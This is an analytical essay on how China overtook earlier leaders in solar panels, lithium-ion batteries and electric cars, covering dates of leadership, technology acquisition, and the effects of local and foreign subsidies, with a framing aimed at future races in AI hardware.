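# How China overtook the incumbents in solar panels, batteries and electric cars, and what that implies for races in AI hardware

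## Who led, who overtook them and when

Chinese firms now make most of the world's solar panels, lithium-ion batteries and electric cars, but they started none of these industries. American and Japanese companies made the first commercial solar cells, Sony sold the first lithium-ion batteries in 1991, and General Motors, Nissan and Tesla built the previous generation of electric cars. In 2025, China produced nearly 75% of the world's electric cars and over 80% of its battery cells, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2026*. In 2024, 97% of the silicon wafers used in solar panels came from China.

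A late entrant is a firm or country that starts producing when others already hold the market and the know-how, and the incumbents are the leaders at that point. China was the late entrant in solar panels, batteries and electric cars. How long it took to pass the incumbents depends a good deal on what one counts, so it helps to know the products and units before the dates.

### What the factories make

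A solar panel begins as polysilicon, silicon that a chemical plant has purified almost completely. Another plant melts it, grows it into a large crystal and saws the crystal into wafers, sheets well under a millimetre thick. A cell maker treats each wafer so that sunlight drives a current through it, and prints metal contacts on it to carry the current away. A module maker wires dozens of cells together and seals them behind glass to make a panel. The industry measures polysilicon in tonnes, and wafers, cells and modules in gigawatts (GW), the power that the finished panels would deliver in full sun.

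Both the size and the growth of "solar output" depend on the stage of production being measured. In the first half of 2025, Chinese plants made 596,000 tonnes of polysilicon, 316 GW of wafers, 334 GW of cells and 310 GW of modules, according to PV Tech's *China's PV industry mid-2025 review* (2025). Wafer output fell 21.4% from a year earlier, while module output rose 14.4%.

A battery cell is the sealed unit in which lithium ions travel between two electrodes, the cathode and the anode. A pack combines many cells with cooling, electronics and a casing, and sits under the floor of the car. Many carmakers assemble their own packs, but far fewer can make good cells. Market shares in "car batteries" refer to the cells, which analysts count in gigawatt-hours (GWh) of energy stored.

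Battery cells differ mostly by cathode. Lithium iron phosphate (LFP) is cheap and needs no nickel or cobalt, but it stores less energy for its weight. Nickel-based cathodes, most commonly nickel manganese cobalt (NMC), store more and cost more. The IEA gives up to 205 watt-hours per kilogram for the latest LFP cells and 265 for NMC. It found that LFP packs were more than 40% cheaper per unit of energy in 2025, partly because LFP is also used in power-grid storage, where weight hardly matters. LFP had over 55% of the electric-vehicle market that year. Chinese firms lead in LFP, while the Korean makers built their business largely on nickel-based cells.

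In nearly all the statistics used here, an electric car is one that can be plugged in. This includes battery-electric cars, which have no engine, and plug-in hybrids, which have one, including the "extended-range" type whose engine mainly charges the battery. Ordinary hybrids are excluded. According to the IEA, battery-electric cars made up 65% of electric-car sales in 2025, so about a third of the electric cars sold that year still burn some petrol. Whether plug-in hybrids are counted affects the date at which BYD overtook Tesla.

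### Capacity, output and utilisation

Utilisation is what factories make in a year (output) divided by what they could make (capacity). According to figures from the IEA's photovoltaic programme in pv magazine USA's *Thirty-five countries now operate GW-scale annual PV markets* (2025), the world's solar wafer plants made 804 GW in 2024 and had a capacity of 1,395 GW. Their utilisation was therefore about 58%.

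That number understates utilisation a little, because capacity grew by 43% during the year, from roughly 975 GW, and many of the new lines can have run for only part of it. Measured against the average of the opening and closing figures, about 1,185 GW, utilisation was 68%. But buyers installed only 602 GW of panels worldwide in 2024 and nearly 700 GW in 2025, according to TaiyangNews' *Global Solar PV Installations Near 700 GW In 2025* (2026), and analysts there estimate that keeping the existing factories busy would take a market of about 1,000 GW a year. The industry has overcapacity, meaning that it can make far more panels than buyers will take at prices that cover cost.

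Plants run far below their rated capacity while their operators are still mastering the process, so low utilisation alone does not prove overcapacity. The IEA estimates that most battery factories need more than five years from opening to come close to their rated capacity. Leaving aside joint ventures with Asian producers, North American firms owned over 35% of the battery capacity in the United States in 2025, but made about 3% of the batteries in the electric vehicles sold that year. Shares of capacity, which governments tend to announce, are therefore a poor guide to who is making the goods.

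### Solar panels

American firms made silicon solar cells for satellites in the 1950s, and Sharp of Japan was mass-producing cells by the early 1960s. Japanese companies, especially Sharp and Kyocera, led the industry when it grew large around 2000, and the German firm Q-Cells joined the leaders a few years later.

Chinese firms entered the solar industry in the early 2000s. According to *Case studies of specific industries*, by Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), private entrepreneurs, with some help from local governments and little from Beijing, made cells for which China had almost no demand and exported nearly all of them to countries that subsidised solar power. Chan (2025), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, names Yingli and Suntech among the firms that took advantage of the European subsidies. In the second half of the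 decade, such firms raised large sums by listing their shares in the United States.

Chinese solar firms increased their production by 76% a year between 2004 and 2013, according to *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, production grew about 160-fold in nine years. China became the largest producer of cells in about 2008 and passed half of world output in about 2011. Both dates could be off by a year, since counts of cells and modules differ and some include Taiwan with the mainland. By 2019 Chinese firms had 63% of world production.

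The 63% is not directly comparable with the 97% for wafers in 2024. Wafers are the most concentrated stage, and counts by firm nationality differ from counts by place of production because Chinese firms also own module plants in South-East Asia. The shift towards China is still clear. The country kept its lead better than its individual firms did. METI records that when the United States and Europe put up trade barriers in the 2010s, Chinese makers failed one after another until Beijing created a large market at home.

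### Batteries

After Sony introduced its first lithium-ion cells in 1991, Japanese makers supplied the electronics industry. Korean makers followed, growing as smartphones spread. Japan's Nissan made the first cars to run on lithium-ion cells, the Prairie Joy in 1997 and the Altra in 1998. When electric cars began to sell in large numbers, the established battery suppliers were Japan's Panasonic and Korea's LG Chem (whose battery business is now LG Energy Solution) and Samsung SDI.

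CATL, now the world's largest battery maker, was founded only in 2011. It took first place in car batteries in 2017, according to Caixin's *CATL Loses Electric-Car Battery Crown as Foreign Firms Muscle In* (2020). It was protected by the battery whitelist, which kept foreign cells out of subsidised Chinese cars from 2015 to 2019. In the first four months of 2020 CATL fell to third, with 21% of the world market, behind LG Chem with 25.5% and Panasonic with 22.9%. Reasons included the end of the whitelist, a slump in Chinese car sales, and Tesla's new Shanghai factory, which bought many of its cells from LG Chem.

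CATL soon recovered. From January to November 2025 it held 38.2% of the world market and BYD, which makes both batteries and cars, held 16.7%, according to CnEVPost's *Global EV battery market share in Jan-Nov 2025* (2026). These are counts by SNE Research, a Korean market-research firm. For Chinese firms as a group there are several figures in circulation, and they measure different things:

- 68.9% is the share of the six Chinese companies among the top ten makers, from January to October 2025, in ChinaEVHome's *Global EV Battery Installations Hit 933.5 GWh in Jan–Oct 2025* (2025). It leaves out all the smaller Chinese makers, and the total includes batteries in ordinary hybrids.
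- Almost 75% is the IEA's figure for all Chinese producers in electric cars in 2025.
- Over 80% is the share of cells made on Chinese soil, whoever owns the plant.

Chinese battery makers' lead is much weaker outside China. The three big Korean makers had only 15.7% of the world market in the first eleven months of 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *K-Battery's EV Market Share Drops 3.5%P... Samsung SDI Falls Two Spots* (2026). Outside China, their share was 37.2%, against nearly 30% for CATL, according to Asia Business Daily's *CATL Approaches 30% Market Share Outside China*. Together, the two counts suggest that the Koreans supplied roughly 10 GWh inside China, under 2% of that market, six years after the whitelist ended. They are still serious competitors elsewhere, but their share outside China fell by 6.8 percentage points in a year. Chinese producers already have over half the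 market in the European Union but just over 5% in the United States, the only major market where their share fell.

### Electric cars

General Motors introduced an electric car, the EV1, in the 1990s and gave it up in 2002. Tesla's Roadster followed in 2008. The Nissan Leaf, launched in 2010, was the first electric car to sell more than 100,000 units. BYD, until then a maker of rechargeable batteries, entered the car business in 2003 and sold its first plug-in model in 2008, around the time the Chinese government began to promote the technology.

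The United States led the world in electric-car sales before 2015. *The rise of electric vehicles in China* (Li, Pham and colleagues) reports that China has led every year since 2016 except 2020, when Covid-19 shutdowns allowed Europe to overtake it. According to the paper, Chinese production rose from 18,000 cars in 2013 to 12.89 million in 2024. That is growth of about 82% a year for eleven years, slightly faster than solar grew over nine, though both started from almost nothing.

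The date a Chinese firm took first place in electric cars depends on whether plug-in hybrids are counted. According to Lewin, Kenney and colleagues (2025), in *The Demise of the Global ICE Industry* (ICE being the internal combustion engine), Tesla was the largest producer at the end of 2021 and BYD passed it in 2024. But the BYD sales they use include plug-in hybrids, which Tesla does not make, and on that count BYD was already ahead in 2022. On battery-electric cars alone, Tesla kept a narrow lead through 2024 and lost it in 2025. The 2024 date is a fair compromise but too imprecise to rely on heavily.

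China made 16 million of the nearly 22 million electric cars produced worldwide in 2025. Chinese carmakers had a smaller share, 60% of the electric cars sold, according to IEA figures reported in Transportation Today's *Nearly one third of cars sold in 2026 will be electric* (2026). Much of the difference comes from foreign brands that build cars in China, where Tesla has its largest factory. According to the IEA (2026), China's electric-car exports doubled to more than 2.5 million in 2025, and in the first half of 2026 they rose by over 120% from a year earlier while total car sales in China fell by over 20%.

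### The three side by side

The table counts first place by country for solar panels and cars and by firm for batteries, in each case using the event with the best-established date. "Lasting majority" means that China's share of the world total rose above half and stayed there. Chinese battery makers, protected by the whitelist, may have supplied half the market before 2020. But LG Chem and Panasonic alone had 48.4% in early 2020, and Samsung SDI and others were also selling, so the Chinese share must have been below half then. For cars, the majority is based on registrations. Lewin and colleagues put these at roughly 6 million in China out of 10.5 million worldwide in 2022; China's share had been just under half the year before.

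| | Solar panels | Car batteries | Electric cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| First commercial production | 1950s | 1991 (Sony, for electronics) | 1990s (modern models) |
| Leaders before China | Sharp, Kyocera, Q-Cells | Panasonic, LG Chem, Samsung SDI | Nissan, Tesla |
| Chinese entry | About 2002 | 2011 (CATL) | 2008 (BYD) |
| First place | About 2008 | 2017 (CATL) | 2016 (country); 2022 to 2025 (BYD over Tesla) |
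| Years from entry to first place | About 6 | 6 | 8 (country); 14 to 17 (BYD) |
| Lasting majority | About 2011 | About 2022 | About 2022 |
| Years from first place to majority | About 3 | About 5 | About 6 (country) |
| Latest share | 97% of wafers (2024) | Almost 75%, by firm (2025) | Nearly 75% by place, 60% by firm (2025) |

The six to eight years that Chinese firms took to go from entry to first place in these three industries are a weak guide to other industries. CATL's founders had already run a company that made phone batteries, and BYD was making rechargeable batteries in the 1990s. Counting from then, the battery interval is about twenty years. The intervals also start at the first Chinese production, although working designs could be bought or copied earlier in all three industries. Finally, people study these three industries because China won them, so they are not a representative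 sample.

### Leading in volume, in cost and in technology

All the dates so far refer to leads in volume, meaning the largest output. A country can also lead in cost, by making a comparable product more cheaply than anyone else, or in technology, by making the best product or knowing the best way to make it. China did not take all three leads at the same time.

Chinese solar makers probably achieved low costs and high volume at about the same time. They had hardly any home market in the 2000s and sold to foreigners who could just as well have bought German or Japanese panels, so they had to be cheap from the beginning. In batteries, volume seems to have come before low cost. CATL took first place inside a closed market and lost it within a year of that market's opening, which would be surprising if its cells had already been much cheaper than its rivals', even allowing for the bad year in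 Chinese car sales. China's cost advantage is clear only later. According to the IEA, battery packs in China were 20% cheaper than in North America and 25% cheaper than in Europe in 2022, and 30% and 35% cheaper by 2025.

Most of the price gap probably reflects a difference in costs, although many Chinese suppliers of cathode material are selling at a loss. CATL had an operating margin of 18% in 2025, while LG Energy Solution would have lost money without American tax credits. The IEA also estimates that production costs in Europe and the United States, before public support, are as much as 50% higher than in China, and lists manufacturing efficiency and automation among the main reasons.

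The lead in technology is harder to date than the other two, and patents, the usual measure, are a crude one. Japan led in battery patents from 2009 until after 2020, when Korea moved into first place and China into second, according to a European Union report cited by Lewin and colleagues. They add that by 2024 Chinese manufacturers were far ahead of the Koreans. On that evidence, China took the lead in battery technology at least three years, and perhaps seven, after CATL took the lead in volume. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues report that Chinese firms filed 89% of the world's solar patents by 2019, about a decade after China became the largest producer. When the solar industry moved to n-type wafers, a newer kind that went from 30% of the market in 2023 to 70% in 2024, it did so almost entirely in Chinese factories.

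For cars, the direction in which money and know-how flow is perhaps a better sign of who leads than patents are. For decades foreign carmakers brought older technology to joint ventures in China in return for access to buyers. In July 2023 Volkswagen agreed to pay $700 million for about 5% of Xpeng, a Chinese electric-car maker. Lewin and colleagues interpret this and similar deals as foreign firms paying for access to Chinese technology. China's lead in batteries has gaps. Korea and Japan still make nickel-based cathode material in large quantities. In solid-state batteries, which replace the liquid inside the cell with a solid, Toyota and Samsung have much the same timetable as BYD, and nobody has started mass production yet.

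In solar and batteries, then, China could be the largest producer for years before it was the most advanced one. This matters for AI hardware because the incumbents' main advantage there is technology. AI hardware here means AI processors, the chips that train and run AI models; high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips placed beside those processors; robots; and drones. For each, the question is how many years a late entrant would need to outproduce the incumbents once a working design is available to it.

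## How Chinese firms acquired designs, machines and know-how

Chinese firms had working designs for solar panels, batteries and electric cars years before they led in any of them. To manufacture a design, a late entrant also needs production equipment, a supply of materials and parts, and process know-how, meaning the recipes, settings and worker skill needed to make a known design in volume with few defects. Firms usually get the design and these other three things from different people and at different times. Design availability, the date when a late entrant has a working design by whatever route, is only the earliest of the dates that matter.

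### Solar panels: buying the factory

Chinese solar firms could find designs easily because silicon cells were about fifty years old when these firms entered the industry, and panels were so standardised that makers competed mainly on price at an accepted quality. Licensing played almost no part. *Innovation and international technology transfer* (de la Tour, Glachant and Ménière, 2010) identifies only one case, a German firm's licence to a Chinese firm in 2008. Foreign investors were not decisive either, since only three of the nine largest solar firms in China had foreign investors or partners.

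The early solar firms needed people who understood cells, and these people came home from abroad. Suntech's founder, Shi Zhengrong, studied at the University of New South Wales in Australia, which Nahm (2023), in *Trailing—or Governing—the Market?*, ranks as by far the most important source of basic technology for Chinese solar firms. Shi then worked for an Australian company, Pacific Solar. Suntech opened its first plant in 2001 in the city of Wuxi, where the local government put in $6 million in return for 75% of the equity, according to Nahm. Government research grants and start-up money drew other scientists back, often to their home towns. De la Tour and colleagues found that 61% of board members at the three largest Chinese solar firms had studied or worked abroad.

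Foreign equipment makers supplied much of the rest. With a turnkey line, the equipment maker installs a complete production line and trains the buyer's staff to run it. The buyer gets compatible machines and a proven process, so much of the process know-how comes with the purchase. Centrotherm, a German maker of cell and module lines, began selling to Chinese customers in 2000, and other firms in Germany, Italy and the United States soon did the same.

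Such a purchase could be quick. In March 2013 the German firm Teamtechnik agreed to supply the Chinese panel maker Yingli with 21 stringers (machines that connect cells in rows), 10 lay-up stations and on-site support. By early May, Teamtechnik had finished the job and begun a month of stability tests, according to pv magazine's *Teamtechnik equips 600 MW of solar plants in China* (2013). German equipment makers had lost heavily the year before, which gave them a strong reason to sell.

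The buyer did not need a background in the industry either. Peng Xiaofeng, who founded the wafer maker LDK Solar in 2006, had made his fortune making gloves and other protective equipment.

de la Tour and colleagues counted the equipment suppliers at each stage of production, using an online industry directory. The table sets their count beside China's share of output and each stage's share of the profit.

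| Stage | Equipment suppliers (2009) | Suppliers of turnkey lines (2009) | China's share of world output (2007) | Share of the chain's profit (2007) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | not counted | not counted | 2.5% | 41% |
| Ingots and wafers | 70 for ingots, 178 for wafers | 1 for ingots, 9 for wafers | under 5% | 41% |
| Cells | 335 | 15 | 27% | 11% |
| Modules | 234 | 26 | 27% | 7% |

Chinese firms were strongest in the stages where the most suppliers competed to sell complete lines, which were also the least profitable stages. The table does not prove that the lines caused this success, because the supplier counts are from two years after the output shares, and some suppliers may have entered the market because Chinese customers were already there. But the interviews also suggest that the lines helped, since firms could start making cells on turnkey lines with little prior experience.

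Know-how then spread quickly from firm to firm. Large panel makers told their equipment suppliers what worked and what didn't, and the suppliers built the improvements into the machines they sold to the next customer, sometimes after a period of exclusivity. Know-how also spread when employees left for rivals or started their own firms. Three companies complained to the researchers about such departures, and the nine biggest had agreements not to hire each other's skilled people. By 2007, seven years after Centrotherm's first sales in China, Chinese companies were mass-producing modules with cells at least as efficient as their competitors', according to Nahm.

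Chinese firms took longer to learn how to make polysilicon. The standard method of purifying silicon, the Siemens process, had been public knowledge for decades, but the established producers kept secret how to control the chemical reactions closely enough to make the material at a competitive cost. American, German and Japanese firms made over 80% of the world's supply in 2007. Capital seems to have been a smaller obstacle than know-how, since a plant making 1,000 tonnes of polysilicon a year cost about $140 million, not much more than the $125 million for a 100-megawatt cell factory.

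Beijing responded by funding research, and by 2006–2007 China accounted for 37% of the world's patented inventions in silicon production, though it made hardly any silicon. Foreign firms also began to sell production technology they had previously kept scarce. In 2011 Germany's Schmid agreed to supply a complete polysilicon factory to a Chinese company, Puxing Chengda, for €300 million, according to pv magazine's *Puxing Chengda to open polysilicon, solar cell and module factories* (2011). The factory was planned to be fully operational within two years. Between 2010 and 2015, Nahm reports, Chinese producers expanded so fast that polysilicon prices fell by more than 70%. By the early 2020s they made 72% of the world's polysilicon.

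Domestic machines came last. In 2009 almost no Chinese firm could supply a turnkey line, although many sold individual machines, which a panel maker could fit into an imported line if its engineers understood the process well enough. The government's 2012 plan called for Chinese firms to make 80% of the country's solar production equipment by 2015. Foreign suppliers lost ground. Bernreuter Research's *Chinese equipment makers capture domestic polysilicon market* reported that GT Advanced Technologies, an American company that had sold reactors to several Chinese polysilicon plants, appeared to have missed out on a later round of investment, while Chinese suppliers won the big contracts.

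### Batteries: from phones to cars

CATL, China's largest battery maker, began as the car-battery business of ATL, which belongs to the Japanese electronics supplier TDK. ATL started making lithium-ion cells for mobile devices such as phones and laptops in 1999. It spun off CATL in December 2011 and no longer held a stake by 2015, according to Caixin's *Newcomer Surges to Top of Electric-Vehicle Battery Market*. CATL therefore started with twelve years of experience making cells for demanding customers, including Apple.

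ATL's start shows that a design can be of little use by itself. By most accounts, its founders licensed a battery patent from Bell Labs in the United States, then found that the cells swelled after repeated charging. They had to fix this themselves by changing the electrolyte.

A car battery also requires knowledge that phone batteries do not. Its cells have to go into a pack with a casing and electronics that manage the energy, and CATL did not know how to build one. It learned from BMW Brilliance, BMW's joint venture with a Chinese carmaker. The venture chose CATL to supply the batteries for its first electric model because of ATL's record, then shared its own knowledge of how to build packs. The details are uncertain because they come from one unnamed person, whom Caixin describes as familiar with the venture's development. The account is plausible, though, because a carmaker that wants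 a local supplier has good reason to teach it.

BYD got into batteries more cheaply. By the usual account, it could not afford automated Japanese production lines in the 1990s, so it split the work into small steps that many workers did by hand with simple tools. Chinese solar firms did something similar on a smaller scale, replacing some imported equipment with workers once their engineers had learned the process. This reduces the capital a late entrant needs, but the firm must understand what a machine does before replacing it, and workers must be able to do the job accurately enough by hand.

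Anyone with the money could buy machinery for making cells. Chinese battery firms first bought coating and winding machines from Japan and Korea, then increasingly from Chinese suppliers such as Wuxi Lead.

#### The iron-phosphate patents

Researchers in North America and France invented lithium iron phosphate (LFP), the cheap battery chemistry in which Chinese firms lead. Hydro-Québec, the Canadian electricity company, held the main patents with the University of Montreal and the CNRS, France's national research centre; one important patent came from the University of Texas. Raw LFP conducts electricity badly. In 1999 Michel Armand of the CNRS solved that problem by coating the material with carbon, and the patent on his method took effect in China in 2008.

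The French news site Enerzine reported that several Chinese battery firms and research institutes tried early on to have the carbon-coating patent for LFP batteries declared invalid, while a Canadian company, Phostech, held the exclusive right to use it. The dispute may have ended in an agreement. *Why LFP batteries are poised to bring down entry-level EV prices* (2022) gives the usual explanation for China's lead, that the patent holders agreed to let Chinese manufacturers use the technology to supply their home market while firms elsewhere developed other chemistries. Hydro-Québec later accepted similar terms for a different technology. In 2018 it licensed its solid-state battery patents to a Chinese firm, Dongshi Kingpower, to make batteries for the Chinese car market (Hydro-Québec, 2018).

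If Chinese firms did have permission to sell only at home, the restriction did them little harm, because China was the world's largest electric-car market from 2016. Patents alone probably did not keep everyone else out of LFP. The European Patent Office revoked one of the core patents in December 2008, after a challenge by the American battery maker Valence, and Hydro-Québec lost its appeal, according to Windpower Engineering's *U.S. tech firm wins appeal in European Patent Office*. In July 2011 the owners announced that they would sublicense the technology more widely, and by then Sony already had a licence for its own batteries (Automotive Industries, 2011). A determined Korean or Japanese firm could probably have obtained the rights. But such firms had a good reason to prefer nickel-based cells, which stored more energy for their weight, when the main complaint about electric cars was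 their range.

Key LFP patents expired in 2022. Three years later, barriers to commercialising LFP remained, according to Shoosmiths' *LFP patents expired* (2025), and Chinese firms still led. This suggests that patents were not the main obstacle for Western producers.

The IEA lists manufacturing know-how first among the reasons for China's price advantage in batteries, according to The Northern Miner's *Batteries enter high demand, low price phase*. China has made more than 70% of all electric-vehicle batteries ever produced, pv magazine's *Global battery industry enters new phase, says IEA* (2025) reports, so most of the people who have learned to make them at scale work there. Materials are another obstacle for competitors. China makes about three-quarters of the world's purified phosphoric acid, which is used in LFP batteries, according to the IEA's *Beyond NMC batteries*, and has proposed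 export controls on its LFP technology.

### Electric cars: the engine stopped mattering

China tried to acquire petrol-car technology through joint ventures with foreign carmakers, but this mostly failed. The foreign carmakers made enormous profits but transferred very little technology, according to Lewin and colleagues. They had no interest in training a future competitor. The Chinese government came to see that catching up in engines would take a long time, which made electric cars more attractive.

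The maker of a combustion engine has to control heat, vibration, wear and exhaust gases all at once, and then match the engine to a gearbox with several speeds. Most of this requires process know-how that Toyota or Volkswagen built up over decades and had no reason to sell. An electric motor has one main moving part and usually needs only a single gear. The battery becomes the difficult and expensive part of the car, and the rest of the drivetrain is mostly power electronics. Chinese firms already had large battery and electronics industries, while most carmakers bought their cells from Asian suppliers and even Tesla depended on Panasonic.

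The new parts were also easy to buy. METI describes how suppliers combine the motor, the inverter (which turns the battery's current into the kind the motor needs) and the reduction gear in one package called an e-axle. A company can buy e-axles and batteries from specialists and concentrate on designing the car. The phone makers Huawei and Xiaomi entered the industry this way, as did the property developer Evergrande. China's phone industry had changed in much the same way in the 2000s, when small firms without research departments could build a phone around a ready-made chip from the Taiwanese company MediaTek. Low-speed electric cars were already in mass production before the boom, and their makers gave the industry another base to build on.

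Some of the incumbents' knowledge remained useful because electric cars still need safe bodies, good suspension and reliable assembly. Some Chinese firms bought that experience outright, as Geely did when it acquired Volvo Cars for $1.8 billion in 2010. Plug-in hybrids also still need an engine. But in extended-range hybrids, the engine mostly charges the battery and can keep to the speeds at which it works best, so a maker can do well with an engine that would be unremarkable in a petrol car.

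Tesla's Shanghai factory, which started production at the end of 2019, often gets credit for training Chinese suppliers. Tesla said that about 30% of the factory's parts came from China at the start, and more than 95% a few years later. Suppliers had to meet Tesla's specifications at Tesla's volumes, which probably raised standards, and they could then offer the same parts to Chinese carmakers.

But it cannot explain where the industry came from. By the time the factory opened, China had led the world in electric-car sales for several years, and CATL was already the largest maker of car batteries. The rapid switch to local parts also suggests that many suppliers were fairly capable before Tesla arrived. Judging by the dates, I think Tesla improved an existing supply chain and gave it a famous customer.

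### How much does copying explain?

Almost every basic design in these industries came from abroad, so Chinese firms copied in a loose sense. Some evidence suggests that they did little else. In 2008 Suntech spent 0.8% of its turnover on research and development and Trina Solar 0.4%, compared with 2% at Germany's Q-Cells and 5% at Schott Solar. Only 1% of Chinese solar patents also had a filing abroad, compared with 15% for Germany and 26% for Japan, and inventors seldom pay for foreign filings on ideas of little value. De la Tour and colleagues learned in interviews that Chinese firms patented minor inventions largely to impress the officials who handed out subsidies. That is a reason to be wary of treating China's very high share of solar patents in later years as evidence of invention.

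The same interviews suggest that these measures miss most of what the firms were good at. Chinese solar companies made many of their improvements on the production line rather than in a research department, and they kept the important ones secret. Nahm also finds that Chinese laboratories generally trailed in the efficiency of their best experimental cells, but Chinese factories matched or beat their competitors in mass production. A firm that could only imitate would have found it much harder to compete in mass production than in the laboratory.

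Chinese firms could buy Centrotherm's production lines, but German and Japanese companies could buy equipment on the same market and had a head start in using it. Access to this equipment may explain how Chinese firms entered the industry, but it can't explain why they overtook the others, which is another reason to doubt that copying is the main explanation. Process improvement, subsidies, cheap loans and scale may all have contributed to the lead, but the evidence on process innovation doesn't show how much each mattered.

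Outright theft did happen. In 2014 American prosecutors charged Chinese military officers with hacking into several companies, including the German-owned panel maker SolarWorld, from which they allegedly stole production and cost data in 2012. But China already made more than half of the world's solar cells by then.

Chinese and foreign battery companies now accuse each other of patent infringement. A Beijing court recently upheld the invalidation of two patents belonging to Korea's LG Chem, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Dismisses LG Chem's Cathode Material Patent*. Caixin's *China Battery Group Plans Patent Pool to Fend Off IP Lawsuits* (2026) reports that Chinese battery makers are preparing a shared pool of patents to defend themselves against a growing number of lawsuits overseas. They have patents to contribute, since Chinese companies and institutes dominate LFP patenting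 in Europe, according to KnowMade's *Chinese Players Shake Up LFP European Patent Landscape*.

### What was hardest to get

In solar, process know-how for polysilicon was the hardest thing to acquire. The chemistry was public and a polysilicon plant cost little more than a cell factory, yet Chinese firms were already the world's largest cell producers when they still made only a small share of the silicon in those cells.

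Process know-how was probably the hardest thing to acquire in batteries too. CATL inherited its knowledge of cells but had to learn about packs from a customer. North American firms own much of the battery capacity in the United States but make few of the batteries, because they lack this know-how.

The battery was the hardest part of an electric car, but Chinese carmakers could get good ones at home because phone-battery companies had already developed them. The success in cars therefore built on the success in batteries, so the two are not separate proofs that a late entrant can win.

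Production equipment was not the hardest thing to acquire in any of these industries. Its makers were mostly foreign, they competed for Chinese customers, and their governments let them sell. Chinese solar firms reached first place about eight years after Centrotherm began supplying them. Without those machines, they would have had to develop their own first. Chinese chipmakers now have to do so, because the most advanced chipmaking machines are barred from sale to China.

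## How subsidies and reserved demand paid for scale

Any firm with enough money could buy a turnkey production line, but young Chinese solar firms rarely had enough. They also had to pay for the whole factory before they knew whether its panels would sell. Governments in China and abroad took on much of that cost and risk.

### What each instrument does to the decision to build

A firm builds a factory when it expects revenue, after running costs, to repay the investment and compensate for the risk. Each kind of public support changes a different part of that calculation. The solar examples in the table come from regulations that Banares-Sanchez and colleagues collected. The examples of car loans and of NIO, an electric-car maker, come from *The Chinese EV Dilemma* (2024), by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington.

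| Instrument | Effect on the firm's calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap land and tax relief | Lowers the cost of entering the industry | Land discounts and tax incentives for solar firms, from 2007 |
| State-bank credit | Provides money that a private lender might refuse, at a lower rate | Car industry loans at about 2% in 2022, half the average rate |
| Government shareholding | Shares the losses if the venture fails | Hefei city paid 5 billion yuan for 17% of NIO's core business in 2020 |
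| Production subsidy | Lowers the cost of the plant or of each unit | Hefei paid 12% of the cost of a new solar line (2018) |
| Innovation subsidy | Lowers the cost of improving the product or process | Guilin paid 10,000 yuan for a certified research centre (2011) |
| Buyer subsidy | Raises sales at a given price | Beijing paid 1 yuan per watt for solar projects (2010) |
| Reserved market | Keeps the strongest competitors away from the buyers | The battery whitelist |

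Cutting the interest rate on a ten-year loan from 4% to 2% lowers the yearly repayment by about 10%, slightly less than Hefei's 12% grant would. Getting the loan at all matters more. Local governments and state-owned companies often guaranteed solar firms' loans, according to *How Solar Developed from the Bottom-Up in China* (Nahm, 2023). These guarantees let banks lend to firms that had no track record and no home market.

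Hefei's production subsidy pays for a factory in Hefei, but a buyer subsidy creates sales for whichever firm has the best offer, and that firm may be foreign. According to *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford centre that studies the Chinese economy, American and European electric-car subsidies benefited carmakers and battery producers in Japan and South Korea. China kept 93% of the gains because it imported few electric cars and used mostly Chinese batteries.

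### Solar: German customers and Chinese cities

The buyer subsidies behind the early growth of Chinese solar firms came from Europe, mainly Germany. A German law of 2000 required grid operators to buy solar power for twenty years at a fixed price, at first about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, many times the wholesale price of electricity. Owners received this price wherever their panels were made, and German electricity customers paid the difference through their bills. Germany was the world's largest solar market in most years of the 2000s, and in some years it installed around half of all new panels. Spain and Italy introduced similar schemes.

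According to Nahm, Chinese solar firms exported more than 90% of what they made before 2009, and installations in China came to less than 2% of production. That share was still only 4% in 2010 and 15% in 2013. China therefore became the largest producer, and passed half of world output, while nearly all its customers were abroad.

City governments in China supplied much of the support for the factories. They control land, influence local labour and state-owned firms, and have considerable discretion over spending. Their officials also compete with each other, because promotion depends partly on local growth. A solar factory raised output and employment within a few years, which made it attractive to ambitious officials. Wuxi backed Suntech, and Xinyu, a smaller city, backed the wafer maker LDK. Solar was typical of Chinese industrial policy. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues cite a study of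 more than 770,000 policy documents, 84% of which came from governments below the national level.

This rivalry explains why factory construction continued when the market was weak. Each city gained the jobs and output of its own factory, while the extra capacity lowered prices for producers everywhere. Local governments kept arranging credit for solar firms after the financial crisis, when European countries cut their subsidies and the world already had too many panel factories.

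Beijing introduced its first national subsidy for solar power later, in 2009, largely to rescue an industry that had lost its export customers. Home demand began to grow noticeably only in 2012. In Nahm's account, the central government mostly reacted to what the cities had done. In wind power, by contrast, the central government moved first, and began to create a home market for turbines as early as 1997. State-owned companies often dominated industries that developed this way.

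### Measuring what the cities' subsidies did

Because some cities subsidised solar firms early, some late and most never, economists can estimate what the subsidies achieved. *Ray of Hope?*, by Banares-Sanchez and colleagues, is the most thorough attempt. They searched a database of Chinese laws and regulations, read every one on solar power, and found 78 city subsidies between 2004 and 2020. Of these, 61 supported installing panels, 27 supported making them and 12 supported innovation, with some overlap. By 2020, 43 of China's 358 cities had at least one subsidy. They then matched the policies to records of 1,718 solar manufacturers. They found that solar policies offering encouragement but no money had no effect.

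A plain comparison of subsidised and unsubsidised cities would be misleading, because a city with a promising solar firm is more likely to subsidise it. The researchers instead used synthetic difference-in-differences, which compares each group of cities that introduced a subsidy in the same year with a weighted average of cities that never had one. The weights make this average follow the same path as the subsidised cities before the policy. The gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect.

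Subsidised cities had 64% more solar-firm patents than their twins, or 8.4 more a year on an average of 13.1. The effect grew over time and was still present 13 years later. The number of firms also rose, as did their revenue, capacity and exports. The effects varied greatly with the kind of subsidy. The table converts the paper's estimates into percentages using the same method as its 64% figure.

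| Type of subsidy | Cities by 2020 | Patents | Number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand (installation) | 30 | +27%, not statistically significant | +3%, not statistically significant |
| Production | 19 | +139% | +46% |
| Innovation, always with production | 10 | +189% | +51% |

The largest estimates are implausible if taken literally. The same conversion would mean that exports rose more than 400-fold in cities with innovation subsidies, presumably because many cities started with no solar exports.

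The weak result for demand subsidies understates their effect on production. A city that pays its residents to install panels creates sales for manufacturers all over China, and a comparison between cities misses most of that effect. Demand subsidies were also the only type that reduced local air pollution.

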